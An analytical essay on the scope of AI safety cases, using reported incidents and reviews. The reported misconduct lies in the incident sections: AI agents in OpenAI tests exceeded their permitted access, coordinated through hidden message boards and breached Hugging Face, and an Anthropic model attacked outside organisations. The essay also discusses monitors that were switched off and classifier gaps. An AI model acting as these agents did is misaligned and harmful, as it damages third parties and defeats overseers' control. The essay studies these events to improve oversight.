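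All of this happened before OpenAI faced any decision about releasing the model, so even a thorough safety case for release would have come too late. This supports the objection by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. OpenAI's account describes safeguards and monitoring rather than a safety case for the tests, so the incident is evidence of how a company set the scope of its safety work, not of a formal case failing.

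OpenAI had limited its scope to its released products. Its customers used models behind automatic reviewers and other controls, which the company left off in these tests. That makes some sense, because controls that keep stopping a model make it harder to see what the model can do. But that reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can raise an alarm without interfering. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and ran it on many training runs and most of its internal coding, but not on these tests.

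Afterward OpenAI ran the same set of tasks with the settings it uses for customers and found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the strongest evidence from either case that a wider scope would have changed what happened. But the estimate is for the monitoring OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the incident and improved its monitors for that kind of behavior.

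OpenAI already had some of the missing information. It says that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alarm on June 27, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage on July 4, the security team closed the weakness it knew about and rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the message board. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had set up another board. The leaders handling the outage had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Someone needed to put together what different teams knew, and a broader scope document alone would not have done that.

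The reviewers of DeepMind's case came close to anticipating the incident. Their list of ways an internal model might cause severe harm includes a test environment that gives an agent too much access. In a short passage on emerging risks, they also warn that many copies of a model might coordinate to do things no single copy could. They dated their paper April 27, 2026, and OpenAI traces the first message between its agents to May 12.

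This suggests that six part-time outsiders can find dangers that matter, but their scenario only loosely matches what happened. They imagined a researcher giving an agent unrestricted internet access by mistake, whereas OpenAI had withheld access and the agents found flaws that let them get around the restriction. The reviewers also listed weakened safety limits in robots, help with bioweapons and attacks on the financial system. A developer who took the whole list seriously in April would have had no obvious reason to start with the danger that resembled what later happened.

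The investigation also had a closed scope. OpenAI set its dates as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records METR's team read were from July 7 onward. METR states that the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's response were out of scope. Because METR disclosed these limits, readers can see that the investigators did not examine why the warnings in May led to nothing, and might otherwise have taken the omission as a sign that nothing was wrong.

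The investigators planned to spend two days but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to give them a fuller set of records. On their third visit they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in the agents' plan, was an agent's name. It usually referred to an agent that coordinated hundreds of others and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The extra days corrected the investigators' picture of how the agents organized themselves, but it is harder to judge whether they changed any main conclusion, since the earlier reports went to OpenAI and not to the public.

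### The exemption for research

The European Union's AI Act likewise does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before a company puts it on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the model was unreleased, the test was internal, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to companies whose models are already on the market. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators also look into accidents on test flights.

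Exempting research is sensible because developers test a model partly to find out whether it is dangerous, and nobody could meet a rule that demanded proof of safety before the first test. The exemption makes less sense when a test affects people outside the laboratory, and under the Act it already doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers do not seem to have settled what happens when a developer plans a contained test and the model gets out.

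The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give enough legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said nobody could read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that companies had to report this incident but may not have to report future ones.

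The argument now has practical consequences. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and of Anthropic, whose model had attacked three outside organizations during tests. They could open in December 2026 or slip to January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption.

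A law with a wider scope might not have stopped the break-in. A duty to report applies only after something has gone wrong. A duty to assess risks beforehand might have led someone to ask why monitoring did not cover these tests, but OpenAI already had its own reasons to ask, as well as several warnings, and did not act in time. A wider law would more clearly benefit everyone else because, as Küsters points out, what the public knows depends on the companies' willingness to publish it. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the EU's AI Office judged insufficient.

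### Scopes that served well

The review and the break-in probably make widening an inquiry look more useful than it is, because in both cases the original scope turned out to be too narrow. Companies seldom publish a technical report on a test that stayed within its intended limits, and reviewers who set out to find flaws in a safety case will nearly always find something it left out.

Suppose developers close 1,000 scopes and ten of them lead to serious accidents. Investigators find that eight of the ten had ignored the chance that agents might cooperate. If 792 of the other 990 had ignored it too, the proportion is 80 percent in both groups, and ignoring it made no difference to the risk. If only 99 of the 990 had ignored it, the accident rate was 8 in 107 for scopes with the omission and 2 in 893 for the rest, so it was more than thirty times as high with the omission. The investigators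 can't tell which is true from the ten accidents alone.

A better study would choose its safety cases before anyone knew how they would turn out. One team would reach a verdict on each case within the developer's scope. A second team would have a fixed amount of extra time, perhaps a month, to widen the scope, and would record its verdict without seeing the first team's. Researchers would then count how often the wider review reversed the decision, only led the developer to narrow its claim, or changed nothing. The DeepMind review mostly pointed toward narrowing the claim or adding to the argument, and the reviewers do not report that any decision changed.

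Serious accidents are rare, so researchers would have to rely mainly on changed verdicts, and they would need many cases. If widening changed one verdict in seven on average, a study of 20 cases would still have almost a 5 percent chance of finding no changes. Researchers would also have to check whether the changed verdicts were better, because a suspicious reviewer with an extra month can persuade a company not to release a safe product.

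Such a study would need safety cases that developers have not published, including uneventful ones. DeepMind's outside reviewers thought their criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases, and METR's investigators admit that a similar concern affected some of their judgments in drafting and redacting their report. Developers might be more willing to join a study that included successes, since it could also show that their boundaries had been wide enough.

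## Can a closed scope stay open to revision?

An engineer can close the scope so that somebody can decide this week, with everyone agreeing to reopen it when there is a reason. This works only if somebody notices the reason while they can still do something about it. Many people hope that this arrangement settles the third point in dispute between Churchman and the engineers, because a developer can redraw a boundary that turns out too narrow.

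### Safety cases that change

British naval engineers revise a ship's safety case over decades, but an AI developer may change a model several times in a year. In December 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases for the most capable models, borrowing from the makers of self-driving cars. The developer pairs each important claim with a measurement and a limit, and writes the argument in a form that software can check. When a measurement crosses its limit, the software marks the claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. Someone then has to repair the argument or change the decision.

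Suppose RobotCorp claims that its checks catch at least 90 percent of the harmful code that testers plant, and testers plant 50 samples a month. If the checks catch only 41 one month, the software flags that claim and then the main claim about harm, so nobody has to reread the whole case to find out what the bad month affects. The threshold for flagging should be set somewhat below 90 percent, though, because checks that really do catch 90 percent would fall short of it in about 38 percent of months by chance, and staff who get that many false alarms will stop paying attention.

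Feakins and colleagues think a safety case was always supposed to be dynamic. They object to a proposal to harden AI safety arguments into fixed standards, because regulators adopted safety cases to get arguments that fit each system. They also criticize researchers who took the British ministry's rules to mean that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling case, and they repeat Kelly's complaint about safety cases that become "shelf-ware". In 2026 Barrett and colleagues extended the idea to the decision-maker who signs, who must show under their method that they can both explain the case and revise their understanding of it.

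### Ways to leave a scope open

The firm that built the hospital's appointment assistant might exclude patients under 16 from its safety case because it has no way to check a parent's consent. If the firm writes down that reason, everyone can see that the exclusion should go once a consent check is built, whereas an unexplained exclusion could stay for years. Ziosi and colleagues do this properly in their survey of risk management, where they leave out monitoring and review to keep the work manageable and add that they may include both later.

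An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving, for example that the assistant can see the calendar but not medical records. If the firm states it, the hospital's IT staff know what to check before connecting a new tool. The firm and the hospital can also agree on which events force a review, such as a new version of the model or a message to the wrong patient, and on who must act and by when.

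An expiry date deals with problems that nobody notices. It works best if the hospital must switch the assistant off when the date passes, because then doing nothing leads to a shutdown. If the date only triggers a meeting and nobody acts, the assistant stays in use for another three months. Google DeepMind's scheming case had no firm date. A developer can set a condition instead of a date. Anthropic argued in its 2025 pilot report that its conclusions would hold for future models "within a specified scope of applicability", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A condition suits fast-changing models better than a date, but somebody has to check whether each new model meets it.

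Monitoring after release can find problems that no one listed, but it is slow to find rare ones. Suppose the hospital's staff read 200 of the assistant's messages a week, and one message in 1,000 goes to the wrong person. In a given week they have an 82 percent chance of seeing no such error, and they need about 15 weeks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to use most of these devices. In each model report they list the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. They update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined those reasons, such as a serious incident with a similar model, a new tool, or a better method of testing. If they deliberately change a model, they must finish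 the update before they put the new version on the market. They must also give the EU's AI Office an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when they are about to release a more capable model. Under the code, the company is the first to judge whether the grounds for an update are reasonable.

### Less than a factor of two

Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest thing to a dynamic safety case in regular use. The company publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and it publicly revised one of its conclusions between August and November 2026.

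The conclusion concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect its models to be improving twice as fast as they did in the best sustained period before AI contributed much, and that AI plausibly be the cause.

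The February report did not properly address this kind of speed-up. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

In its next report, published on August 14, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, but "by less than a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor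 of 1.97.

METR had access to Anthropic's data and staff from August 12 to October 29 and published its findings on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not. METR's wider assessment covered progress up to October. Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the speedup.

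Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how its prospectus changed:

- On October 26 Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2 it added that this had already happened in the past. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10 it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It removed a line stating that none of its current models exceeded it.

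The day before the last change, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was based on a forecast of the company's research as a whole.

The August sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the impression of a margin that the company's own figures did not support. Churchman's analysts could similarly mislead a manager while being completely frank. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

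The measurements were also too rough for a sharp line at two. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. A company that waits for its best estimate to reach 2.0 will often act late. By the same rule used for accepting a hypothesis, if failing to reopen a case after a crossing is nine times as bad as reopening it needlessly, the company should reopen it once the chance of a crossing passes 10 percent. Anthropic's private remark in August that a crossing was plausible should therefore have been enough to reopen the case.

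At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in the 118 days between July 15 and November 10 as it used to make in nearly eight months. With a review every six months, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would happen between reviews, so an interval that was short enough in 2025 may be too long now.

The timing doesn't show that METR's review caused the change. Three days before METR published, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold, although METR had finished investigating by then and the company probably knew the findings. The change in conduct is also hard to see from outside. The company has published plans for this stage, which include recording its important AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behavior by staff and other AI systems, but in the November 10 filing it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the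 threshold.

### Decisions nobody can take back

Reopening a case helps only if someone can still change the decision. Churchman's warning about irreversible steps applies fully to publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't recall those copies even if it revises its safety case the next day.

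Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw that would cause $1 million of harm a month. If the developer runs the model itself, checks it every three months and switches it off when it finds the flaw, the flaw can do at most $3 million of harm, so the expected loss is at most $60,000. If the developer publishes the weights and people use them for three years, the flaw would do $36 million of harm, so the expected loss is $720,000. A benefit of $200,000 would justify running the model but not publishing it. Monthly reviews would cut the expected loss from running the model to $20,000, but no schedule of reviews would reduce the expected loss from publishing it.

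The example assumes that harm builds up steadily. If someone could get instructions for a weapon on the first day, switching the model off in the third month would help much less. Publishing a weak model may add almost nothing to what people can already download, and then it hardly matters that nobody can take it back.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but a developer can delay it by first running the model on its own computers for six months. That would reveal some flaws, but not those that appear only after outsiders retrain the model to remove its safeguards, unless testers try this first. The safety case for publication has to cover everything people might foreseeably do with the model for as long as they use it, based on the evidence available on the day of publication.

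Some less obvious decisions are irreversible too. In their trial of RobotCorp's safety case, Barrett and colleagues discuss three timing problems: the delay between finding a problem and responding to it, growth in the agent's abilities while the claim is still in force, and code already inside robots that customers have bought. Similarly, a company that uses AI for research can withdraw a model that its engineers have used for four months, but it can't easily undo what the model contributed to its successor.

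### Who reopens the case

The compromise weakens when whoever writes a safety case also decides whether to reopen it. Anthropic invited METR in, but could decline individual requests for data and redact what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions, but noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company could have vetoed publication of that review, but it neither did so nor redacted anything.

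In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an August commentary, Mowshowitz expected the leading companies to change or work around a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He also expected them to treat a threshold as crossed when it had not been, if the danger was obvious. Anthropic's November announcement counts against the cynical first half of this prediction, because the company declared the threshold met on the basis of forecasts, before it had conclusive measurements.

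But Zinner found no separate announcement, so people had to learn of it from a stock-market filing. Investors can sue a company that hides an important risk, and this may be part of why the company kept updating that document. People the risk might harm but who don't own shares have no similar way to make a company reopen its safety case. Outsiders also can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic hasn't published which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

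If permission ends on an expiry date, the author loses some of this power, because they have to persuade somebody to let them continue. This works only if an outsider, such as a regulator or a customer, can enforce the date. The outsider would also need to see the evidence, which a regulator could do in private without showing other developers how to go faster.

### What nobody is watching

A trigger can also fail because it covers only what was already in scope. If a company's trigger is a model that can replace all its researchers, a model that makes them twice as fast will not set it off. METR raised this objection in May. An outsider who read the whole argument could see the problem, but no test of the original trigger would have revealed it.

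Existing safeguards can have gaps too. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the software filters that block dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the discovery led the company to change an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An earlier review that trusted the classifiers would have confirmed the old rating. Models also scored so high on Anthropic's best tests of research ability, according to the same commentary, that the tests could no longer measure further improvement.

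Triggers for revision work better when they include other people's accidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A developer could also let outsiders request a review for any reason and promise a written answer within a month. Many of the requests would be worthless, and reading them would take staff time, but the developer would no longer be the only one deciding what to look for.

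### A record of reviews

Defenders of the compromise can reply that a dated, revisable safety case is better than none. The Anthropic episode supports them. Because Anthropic had set a threshold of two and stated which side of it the company was on, METR could show that the August report understated the speed-up. If the company had written only that it was monitoring its progress carefully, nobody could have corrected it.

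The reply is weaker when the real alternative is to wait. A case labeled "provisional" can make people comfortable with a release they would otherwise have postponed, and if nobody ever reopens the case, the label has misled them. People could keep records to find out whether reopening works.

For every review, a developer would record when it closed the scope, when the first evidence of a problem reached anyone in the company, when it reopened the case, who asked for the reopening, and what changed as a result. Rewording a claim is a much smaller change than adding a safeguard or withdrawing a model. Independent reviewers would need access to these entries, including those about warnings the company decided to ignore.

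If reopening works, the record should show some decisions reversed before most of the possible harm had happened. Some reviews should have started with outsiders or with problems missing from the original list. Some safety cases should have expired, and the company should have stopped the uses they covered. If a worthwhile review changes a decision one time in ten, the probability of forty reviews without a changed decision is about 1.5 percent. Such a record would suggest either that the original cases were unusually good or that the reviews were a formality. Reviewers could tell the difference by planting a serious error in a few cases and seeing whether anyone reopened them.
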